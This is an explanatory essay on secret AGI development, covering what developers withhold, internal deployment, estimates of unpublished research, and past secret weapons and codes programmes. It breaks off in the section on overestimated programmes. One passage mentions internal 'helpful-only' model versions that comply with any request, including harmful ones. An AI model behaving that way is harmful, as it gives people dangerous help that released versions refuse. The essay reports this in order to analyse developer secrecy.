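# Secret AGI development and the research that AI developers do not publish

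## What does it mean to develop AGI in secret?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its development is secret when people outside the project cannot see the work. GPT-4 is a small example of a capability that existed before the public knew of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished training the model in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023. For most of those seven months, the best model OpenAI offered the public was GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers, while GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

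Some outsiders did know, because from August 2022 OpenAI recruited experts from other institutions, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour in early versions. The secrecy was partial, as it usually is, so a claim that somebody is developing AI "in secret" means little unless it specifies what they are hiding, from whom, and for how long.

### Three kinds of secrecy

A well-known company can still keep its research secret. It may not publish its methods, results and failed experiments, such as how it designs the network, how it picks its data, and which ideas it tried and dropped. The company mainly wants to keep this work from rivals, but the public can't see it either. This kind of secrecy can last indefinitely. With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and how it had put the dataset together, and it set no date for publishing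 any of this. It did plan to show more technical detail to some third parties who could advise it on what to disclose. Failed experiments probably stay hidden longest, because they don't lead to products that outsiders can study.

An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, whether or not anyone has announced it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed, without data, that the gap between a capability first existing and its announcement is typically about three to nine months. Some models may never be released. Safe Superintelligence was founded to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and has no stated need to sell anything before that. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the company will very likely keep its earlier models internal. The AI Futures Project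 expects that even within a company, only a few walled-off teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the first AGI could do.

A covert project is one whose existence or purpose somebody hides. It could be a state programme, a private group that has never announced itself, or a team inside a famous company whose colleagues think it is doing something else. The people who don't know about the project differ from case to case. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union, as an essay from the AI Futures Project points out. Its author expects the same pattern with AGI, with the Chinese government finding out about a secret American project while the American public does not. A covert project stays covert until someone leaks it, finds it or announces it, so nobody can say how long one typically lasts.

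One organisation could do all of this at once, using an unpublished method to train an unreleased model in a team that the rest of the company doesn't know about. How feasible this is depends partly on the technology. The AI Futures Project thinks a developer could keep AGI secret if it arrives within a few years, but not if the training were inherently hard to conceal, for instance if the system had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

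### Why people cannot agree on what AGI is

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that a survey of the technical literature about twenty years ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. "General intelligence" has no agreed definition either, and the definitions in use today differ in important ways.

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks" instead. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats company definitions like these as political instruments, which seems fair, since each company decides for itself what counts as reaching AGI. The AI Futures Project sets a much higher bar, requiring a system to be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive job.

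*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower bar, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To try to measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on about a century of test results, and gave each ability 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Newer models have since overtaken both, but these results show why the choice of definition matters. A system could do a great deal of paid work and still fail the memory test, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

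The disagreement over what counts as AGI became very public in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software that kept OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. It scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers use to compare models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers replied that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

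That argument was about a model whose scores anyone could look up, so the question of whether some laboratory secretly has AGI may have no clear answer, even for someone with full access to the laboratory. Evidence could settle a more specific question, such as whether the laboratory has a model that can run a research project for a month without help.

### How a developer makes a model

Before training a large model, a developer trains many small ones to test whether changes to the network's design, the mix of data or the training settings help. Most of the knowledge a company might want to hide comes from these experiments.

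Next come scaling tests. The developer trains the same recipe at several sizes and extrapolates to a size it has not yet tried. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. C is the compute, or the amount of calculation used in training. The constants a, b and c come from the small models. b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the big run began, predicted its final loss almost exactly. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of programming problems. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of problems,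 and OpenAI says some abilities remain hard to predict. Still, a developer with a good set of small runs can predict quite a lot about a large model before it finishes training.

The final training run then produces the model that the company means to release. People usually mean this expensive part when they talk about "training" a model. In this run, GPT-4 learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet and licensed sources.

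Developers then train the model further. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This made GPT-4 easier to use and control, but its average score on multiple-choice exam questions was the same without it. Much of the model's ability was evidently there in August 2022, before the months of refinement. This may not hold for newer models, because developers have since put far more effort into this later training.

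Testing overlaps with the further training, because the developer trains the model to correct faults that testers find. One final run can leave a company with several versions of a model, only one of which it releases to the public. OpenAI's testers worked with an early version of GPT-4 that gave more detailed help with harmful requests than the launched version did. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, used by developers in research, that comply with any request, including harmful ones. Some secrecy can therefore continue after a release, because insiders may still have a version with abilities that the public version refuses to use.

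All these stages need compute, which people measure in money, chips, or FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications). Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, counts as two. An H100's rated speed is about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

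A figure like that covers one training run. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses for experiments, data generation and training, including final runs, but not the compute used to answer customers' questions. Someone who knows only the size of the final run does not know how much experimenting came before it.

### Internal deployment

A model can be useful to its developer long before its release. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees might use such a system to write code, prepare training data or run experiments for the next model.

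Stix and colleagues gave two reasons why a company might prefer to keep its best model for internal use only. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that could do part of their work might be worth more to the company than the revenue from selling it. Keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from using, studying or copying it. But companies want revenue, which has so far led them to release most of what they announce. Stix and colleagues expected the reasons for keeping models internal to outweigh revenue as models came closer to automating research. They admitted, however, that very little was public about how companies used their models internally, and their evidence for a trend in 2025 was a handful of cases.

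Internal deployment is more than a delay in release because the hidden model can help build its successor. If it helps a lot, the gap between insiders' AI and the public's could grow while nobody outside sees any change.

### From open publication to withholding, 2015–2023

OpenAI's own documents show how far one leading developer moved away from open publication in eight years. The post that announced its founding (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders argued that it could do this because it had no financial obligations. The post did not promise to publish everything, though people often remember it that way. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our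 traditional publishing in the future".

The first famous case came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model, and the company released a technical paper and a much smaller version for researchers. It held back the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonation and spam in bulk. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the work and hoped mainly to gain time for a debate. In May it settled on a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while partners in AI and security studied the largest.

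OpenAI published the full model, with code, after nine months. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it said it could not be aware of every threat, and other groups had released larger models. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls the fear "a misplaced worry" but credits the episode with teaching the company to release models step by step so that society can adjust.

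When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model but withheld the method, the reverse of what it had done with its model in 2019. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains no details of the architecture, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Its chart of the scaling curve sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Charter had anticipated the safety concern, but the competitive one was new. Because either reason could justify withholding the same information, an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced the decision. Other frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, also withhold some of their research.

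### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about secret AGI tend to conflate three questions: how much research is hidden, how far ahead of published research it is, and whether unknown developers are doing any of it.

The disclosure rate, the share of all research done that becomes public, indicates how much is hidden but not how good the hidden research is. A company might publish a tenth of its work and have no lead, because its rivals made the same discoveries and hid them too. Another might publish nearly everything and still spend half a year as the only one with access to a model well ahead of all others. A lead therefore has to be measured separately, in time or capability. Even a complete account of what OpenAI and Google DeepMind withhold would not show whether an unknown group is also developing AGI.

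With GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI hid most of the method and the public waited about seven months for the model, but the company building it was already well known.

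## What can be inferred from published work about the work that is not published?

Counting a company's papers shows how much it has published. To work out how much it has kept back, an outsider also needs the disclosure rate. Call the visible research V, the total T and the disclosure rate d. By definition V = dT, so T = V/d, and subtracting the visible part leaves the hidden part H:

H = T − V = V(1 − d)/d

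If a developer discloses half its research (d = 0.5), the unpublished part is as large as the published part. At d = 0.1 it is nine times as large, and at d = 0.01 it is 99 times as large. A company that has published 100 papers could have 100, 900 or 9,900 papers' worth of unpublished work, and the published papers would look the same in each case. Anyone who claims that unpublished AI research far exceeds published research must therefore base their estimate of d on something other than the papers.

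When the disclosure rate d is low, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate of the hidden part. Guessing 1% when the true rate is 2% puts the hidden part at 99 times the visible part instead of 49. The rate depends on what one counts, since a company might publish a tenth of its useful ideas but only a hundredth of its experiments. It also changes over time. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that developers now reveal least about their most advanced models, including how they train them. Applying a disclosure rate from ten years ago to today's papers would probably underestimate the hidden part.

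### Comparing inputs with outputs

One way to estimate d is to compare what a developer publishes with how much research it should produce given its money, staff and compute. Suppose a company employs 500 researchers, and researchers at similar but more open institutions each publish two papers a year. The company should then produce enough research for about 1,000 papers a year. If it publishes 50, the implied disclosure rate is 5%, and there is nineteen times as much unpublished research as published research.

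In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how science works, and his team posted a preprint on 317 AI companies that had each been valued at more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them had never led a paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

Many of the other 4,492 presumably sell, support or run the products, so we can't assume that they were all doing secret research. The count of papers is also too low. According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, Ioannidis's team counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, but not blog posts or technical reports. Many AI companies publish mainly in those two forms. Overcounting the researchers and undercounting the publications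 both make the amount of hidden research look larger than it is.

The method also assumes that money turns into results at a normal rate. Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a valuation of $9 billion, had no peer-reviewed papers validating its technology, a practice Ioannidis named "stealth research". An estimate based on the company's funding would have credited it with a large store of hidden science, but the technology was a fraud. The estimate can also be too low if a developer's own unreleased models make its researchers more productive than those in the comparison group.

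Compute is a better input than headcount for estimating unpublished work, because an analyst can sometimes separate the compute used for released models from the compute used for everything else. A few measurements of this split exist for known companies. They show how much compute a developer used, but not what it learned.

### Estimating the backlog from the delay

If a developer finishes 100 papers a year and holds each one back for six months, 50 papers are waiting at any time. The backlog is the yearly rate multiplied by the delay in years:

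100 × 0.5 = 50

Google DeepMind reportedly has a policy like this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Those reports do not include the number of papers under embargo, so the size of the real backlog can't be worked out from them.

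When a developer starts delaying its papers by six months, publications fall for that period and then return to the old rate, so the backlog stops growing but readers stay half a year behind. During the first six months, an outsider can't tell the delay from a decision to stop publishing.

Estimating unpublished work from the typical delay of published papers gives only a minimum, because it misses papers that are never published. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. If a developer delays 100 papers a year by six months and permanently suppresses another 20 each year, then after five years it has 50 papers waiting and 100 that will never be published. The estimate would include only the 50.

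### Estimating the total from independent discoveries

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In principle, this method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of ideas.

Suppose one laboratory has found 40 ideas, another has found 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first laboratory has found 10 of the second one's 50, or a fifth. If it has also found a fifth of all the ideas there are, then its 40 ideas imply a total of 200. In symbols, with n1 and n2 for the two lists, m for the overlap and N for the total:

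N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The laboratories have 80 different ideas between them, which leaves an estimated 120 of the 200 that neither has found. Because the overlap is so small, a slight change in it would change the estimated total considerably. The total would be 250 if they had shared 8 ideas and 167 if they had shared 12. Epidemiologists often use a version of the formula adjusted for small samples, as in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which lowers the total here to 189.

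That study also gives four conditions for the method to work. The population must be closed, people must be able to match entries between the lists reliably, the lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each list. AI research probably breaks all four. New ideas become possible all the time, two companies may describe the same trick so differently that nobody notices the match, and some ideas are much easier to find than others.

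The lack of independence is probably the most serious problem. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities follow the same leads, so they share more ideas than they would by chance. If that raised the overlap in the example from 10 to 25, the estimate would fall to 80, even though the true total would still be 200. Rivals that deliberately avoided each other's research areas would make the estimate too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count disease cases, strongly recommends using at least three sources, because an extra source is needed to check whether the others depend on each other.

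Even with three sources, estimates of how many studies are missing can vary widely with the assumptions used. Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010), in *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, tried to estimate how many studies of hepatitis B booster doses their own search had missed. They had found 34 through databases, reference lists and personal contacts. Their best-fitting model treated the three sources as independent and implied 5 missing studies. Models that allowed for various kinds of dependence gave anything from 3 to infinity. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, explains that the lists can't determine the total unless the analyst assumes some lack of dependence between them. Nobody was trying to hide these medical studies from a rival, as AI developers may do with their research.

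This method is harder to apply to secret research than to fish, because uncaught fish already exist, whereas the 120 missing ideas may be ones that nobody has had yet. The calculation estimates how much there is to discover, but it can't show how much of that somebody has already discovered and concealed.

One could study concealment by taking a secret list and checking how much of it other people later found. Security researchers have come close to doing this with software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. In the dataset behind *Taking Stock* (2017), at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reported a much lower rate for a stockpile of flaws and exploits. Others had found about 5.7% of the stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. If they had found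 5.7% of the remaining stockpile each year, the total after 14 years would have been about 56%, so some flaws were probably much harder to find than others.

Neither rate applies to AI, where rediscovery may well be faster because a handful of companies are working towards the same goal from much the same literature. But the vulnerability figures suggest that some secret discoveries stay exclusive for many years, and that the measured rate can differ threefold depending on whose list is used.

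### What silence is worth as evidence

For a project that publishes nothing, the formula is no help, because V and d are both zero. All an outsider has is the absence of any sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that absence should count:

P(project | silence) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)t)

Here p is the probability that the project exists, estimated before considering the silence, s is the probability of silence if the project exists, and t is the probability of silence if it doesn't.

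Suppose an outsider starts with a 5% probability that some group is running a covert AGI project. With no project there is nothing to notice, so t is 1 (ignoring false rumours). If a real project would have a 30% chance of leaving no trace, silence lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.6%:

0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) ≈ 0.016

Suppose the probability that a secret project exists starts at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a real project would have a 90% chance of leaving no trace, finding no trace lowers that probability only to about 4.5%. From any starting point, finding no trace lowers the probability a lot when projects are hard to hide and hardly at all when they are easy to hide. It can't raise the probability if there would certainly be no trace when no project exists. Good secrecy can then at most leave the probability unchanged, so the lack of evidence doesn't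 support the claim, which people sometimes make, that a project exists and is well hidden.

So people who disagree about what silence proves mostly disagree about s, which depends on whether anyone can notice a project and is free to talk about it. Outside evaluators are among the few people who see unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to an October 2026 Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If evaluators need permission to speak, their silence about a model is weaker evidence that there is nothing to report.

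Silence is evidence of a secret project only if it is more likely with such a project than without one, so an outsider must have had reason to expect publications. Suppose a group that has published every year stops, and an outsider had put the probability of a secret project at 5%. If such a project would silence the group 80% of the time, and the group would otherwise have a 10% chance of stopping for reasons such as retirement or a change of subject, the probability rises to about 30%. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made this kind of inference in 1942, after papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals.

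When an AI company stops publishing today, that is weaker evidence of a secret project, because AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to stop. If a company would stop publishing 60% of the time even without a secret project, its stopping raises the probability of such a project only from 5% to about 6.6%.

### Can outsiders judge how close anyone is?

To quantify any of this, outsiders need some idea of how far a hidden project could have got and what it would look like from outside. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they are badly placed to judge. He was mainly writing about public warning signs, and thought that no event short of AGI itself would make it common knowledge that AGI was near, as a fire alarm does for a fire, letting people leave without feeling foolish.

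Part of his argument is that the people with the most knowledge determine when a technology arrives, while nearly everyone else judges the timing from average knowledge. If an AI researcher can't see how to build AGI, that is only weak evidence that the leading group can't, since the leaders may have techniques that outsiders don't know exist.

Yudkowsky uses flight and nuclear energy as examples of technologies that seemed distant, even to the people who built them, shortly before they arrived. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. By the final months Fermi could see how to do it, but people outside the project probably still thought it was decades away even when the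 reactor was running at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky therefore gave substantial probability to AGI arriving the same way, with "not much sign visible outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima".

If Yudkowsky is right, an outsider's feeling that AGI is far off is weak evidence that it is, because the outsider would feel much the same even if a hidden group were close. That doesn't make a hidden group more likely. Yudkowsky says that predictions of "fifty years" are no sure sign that a breakthrough is happening out of sight, since people were also predicting fifty years sixty years earlier.

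In the discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a commenter named Sarah, who worked on applications of AI, agreed that a secret laboratory at Google or Baidu might already have strong AI, but said that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. She also proposed a test based on her reactions to new papers from the top conferences. About half the time she was amazed at what AI could do, and half the time at what it still couldn't. She would not expect such an even split if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless the researchers were more strategic about secrecy than people usually are.

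This argument was reasonable in 2017 because the leading laboratories still published freely. It is weaker now. A company that reviews papers for commercial value before releasing them is being strategic in the way she doubted people would be, and its published work could look unremarkable even if its private work were well ahead.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, accepted much of Yudkowsky's conclusion but not the historical evidence for it. The only source for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, in which he may have embellished the story. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so his forecast may not have been bad. Most importantly, people looking for failed predictions chose these cases, and Aird thought they could have found four examples about as easily if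 experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

Some readers were unconvinced, and one objected that even if Fermi's 10% estimate was well judged, it showed how little of the necessary information he had four years before his reactor worked. This seems the better point about secrecy, because it concerns how much anyone could have known, and Fermi knew more than almost anyone. But Aird's complaint about selection still stands, because we can't tell from a few famous surprises how often outsiders are surprised.

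Aird also doubted that the bomb was a good model for AI. Governments kept nuclear work secret from early on, while in 2020 non-military laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI led AI research and, if anything, seemed worryingly open. Some outsiders, including Soviet leaders, also knew about the bomb project despite the secrecy. The point about openness is much weaker now, because the same companies reveal far less about their methods. But outsiders still know that the companies exist and what they are trying to build, which most people could not have known about the Manhattan Project.

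In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) questioned the fire alarm analogy. She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that societies usually recognise a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. A commenter on the essay replied that the response to COVID-19 was poor evidence that people coordinate ahead of a risk. Grace's account fits the known AI companies better than a covert project, because evidence can't build up in public if none of it gets out. The argument in September 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived bears on Yudkowsky's prediction. It is what one would expect if no sign short of AGI, and perhaps not even AGI itself, can settle the matter for everyone.

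### Why a large hidden volume need not mean a large lead

Even if someone established that a developer discloses only 1% of its research, the developer might still be no further ahead than its rivals.

Much of the unpublished work is probably failed experiments, since most of the changes that developers try on small models presumably don't help. A record of these failures saves a company from repeating them, but it doesn't make a model more capable. Companies also hide embarrassing results, so withheld research isn't always ahead of published research. DeepMind held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others, according to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

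Different companies also hide the same discoveries. If five companies have each made the same 20 discoveries and published none of them, adding up their secrets gives 100, but there are only 20. None of the five has a lead over the others, though all are ahead of university researchers who have to rely on the published literature.

A company that has a unique idea keeps its advantage only until others find it. If rivals typically reach the same idea six months later, the lead is about six months, whether the company has ten such ideas or a thousand. Employees who change jobs can shorten the lead, because they take what they know with them even if they leave every document behind. University ties may also shorten it. Herald Business reports that 38% of the 1,988 company authors Ioannidis's team identified also held posts at universities or research institutions, although people who publish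 are probably less secretive than those who don't.

Small secret improvements can add up to a substantial lead if their effects combine. Ten improvements that each cut the compute needed for training by 10% would, if their effects multiply, reduce it to about 35% of the original amount (0.9^10). A rival with none of them would need almost three times as much compute for the same result, and a rival that had found five on its own would need about 1.7 times as much. Estimating the lead therefore requires knowing which improvements the rival lacks and whether they combine, which can't be inferred from the number of unpublished papers.

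Finally, companies have good reasons to announce a success even when they hide how they achieved it. Publishing a method often earns an AI company little. Google described the architecture behind today's language models in a 2017 paper and patented parts of the technology, but "no one paid Google for it", the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told 许. But showing what a model can do attracts customers, investors and recruits. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced on Twitter that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Hammersley (2026) remarks in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that the mathematician didn't wait to write a preprint. Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious security flaws, while giving only a small group of organisations access to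 it.

That incentive could weaken if companies stop releasing their most capable models. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a November 2026 Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. A company that did so would have no launch to promote, though it might still want investors to know about the models.

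## How well did outsiders judge secret research programmes in the past?

Outsiders have missed some secret programmes entirely and feared others that hardly existed. Enough is now known about the seven cases below to compare what outsiders believed with what was actually happening. All seven concern codes or weapons, and in each case a government wanted secrecy, so they are a better guide to state secrecy than to commercial secrecy.

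### Hidden leads in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a practical system of this kind.

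Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already invented public-key cryptography in secret. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, James Ellis had the idea in 1969 after reading a secret Bell Labs paper from the 1940s. In the Bell Labs scheme, the receiver of a telephone call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the caller needs no key. Ellis proved that encryption could work in a similar way, though Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, calls his version thoroughly impractical. Clifford Cocks worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a method closely related to Diffie and Hellman's in 1974.

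Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this, and GCHQ made it public only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The dates come from GCHQ's own papers and could be self-serving, but Schneier reports that experts believe the claims, and Diffie accepted them too, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

The technical publisher O'Reilly dates Ellis's internal report to 1970. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the basic idea, four years ahead on RSA and two years ahead on agreeing a key. GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, but its lead ended when other people made the same discoveries. After that, it was mostly hiding the fact that it had been first. Academic cryptographers could hardly have noticed the work, which needed only three mathematicians writing internal reports and no laboratory.

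IBM's lead on another secret lasted longer. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the designers had built in a hidden weakness, or "trap door". Coppersmith (1994), one of the ten developers he names, explained what the team had actually been hiding in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

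They knew of an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that works against many ciphers. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes the message bits with bits of a secret key, k, using an operation called exclusive or (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. If the attacker compares the two results, the key cancels out:

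(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

So the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. DES then passes the bits through lookup tables, which turn a given difference into some differences more often than others. The attacker can work out the key by following the most likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds for enough pairs of messages.

The IBM team chose DES's tables to make differential cryptanalysis hard. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. Breaking DES with this attack takes about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. He says the designers kept the attack secret, after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing it would have weakened America's advantage in cryptography over other countries.

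Parts of differential cryptanalysis appeared openly in 1988, the year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on it. They published their first papers on it soon after 1990. In their 1993 book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they note that DES had until then withstood every attack in the open literature. IBM and the NSA had been roughly 15 years ahead of public researchers.

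The people who suspected a trap door were right that IBM was hiding something, but the secret was a technique for attacking ciphers. Academic cryptographers could study the published tables, but they didn't know what to test for until they learned the technique. They could then see that the tables resisted it much better than random ones would, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about it, as the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* points out.

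### The atomic bomb and Biopreparat

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and built whole towns, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred its existence from a gap in published research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split by themselves, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

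Physicists first tried to withhold work on chain reactions in the spring of 1939, while Nazi Germany was arming, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. When they eventually succeeded, a Soviet reader took the absence of papers as a clue that the research had become secret. The *Physical Review* printed many of the missing papers after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

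Flerov was unusually well placed to notice the lack of publications. He knew which physicists ought to have been publishing, and everyone in the field knew the work might lead to a bomb, a possibility that *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes as "common knowledge" in 1939. His own discovery should also have attracted attention abroad. Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the man who led the Soviet bomb project, as later saying that the complete lack of an American response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets there was a secret American project.

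Even so, the lack of fission papers in the journals showed Flerov only that a project probably existed. It couldn't show the project's size, its approach to making the bomb or its progress, and it took spies to find out more. The story also comes from people who already knew he was right. Physicists who had moved to radar would have stopped publishing on fission too, so another reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the same journals and been wrong.

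The Soviet Union later kept a large biological weapons programme secret for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, while it was starting a huge expansion of the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken. It used five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many of the latter belonged to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and others came under the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture.

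Outsiders did get one strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Some Western officials suspected a breach of the treaty, but at about that time a senior British official still described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. The West began to learn the programme's real size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. Wright (2001) says in an obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, that Biopreparat's network employed several thousand scientists and technicians. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992, and the public learned who Pasechnik was only in 1994.

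Thousands of people had therefore kept the secret for about 15 years. It helped that the laboratories and fermenters for making biological weapons look much like those for making vaccines. An analyst could know that an institute existed, and even what equipment it had, without knowing what its staff were making.

### Programmes that outsiders overestimated

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Allied physicists feared for most of the war that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany's research effort never produced a bomb or even a working reactor. The Allies sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind their own armies to find out how far the Germans had got.

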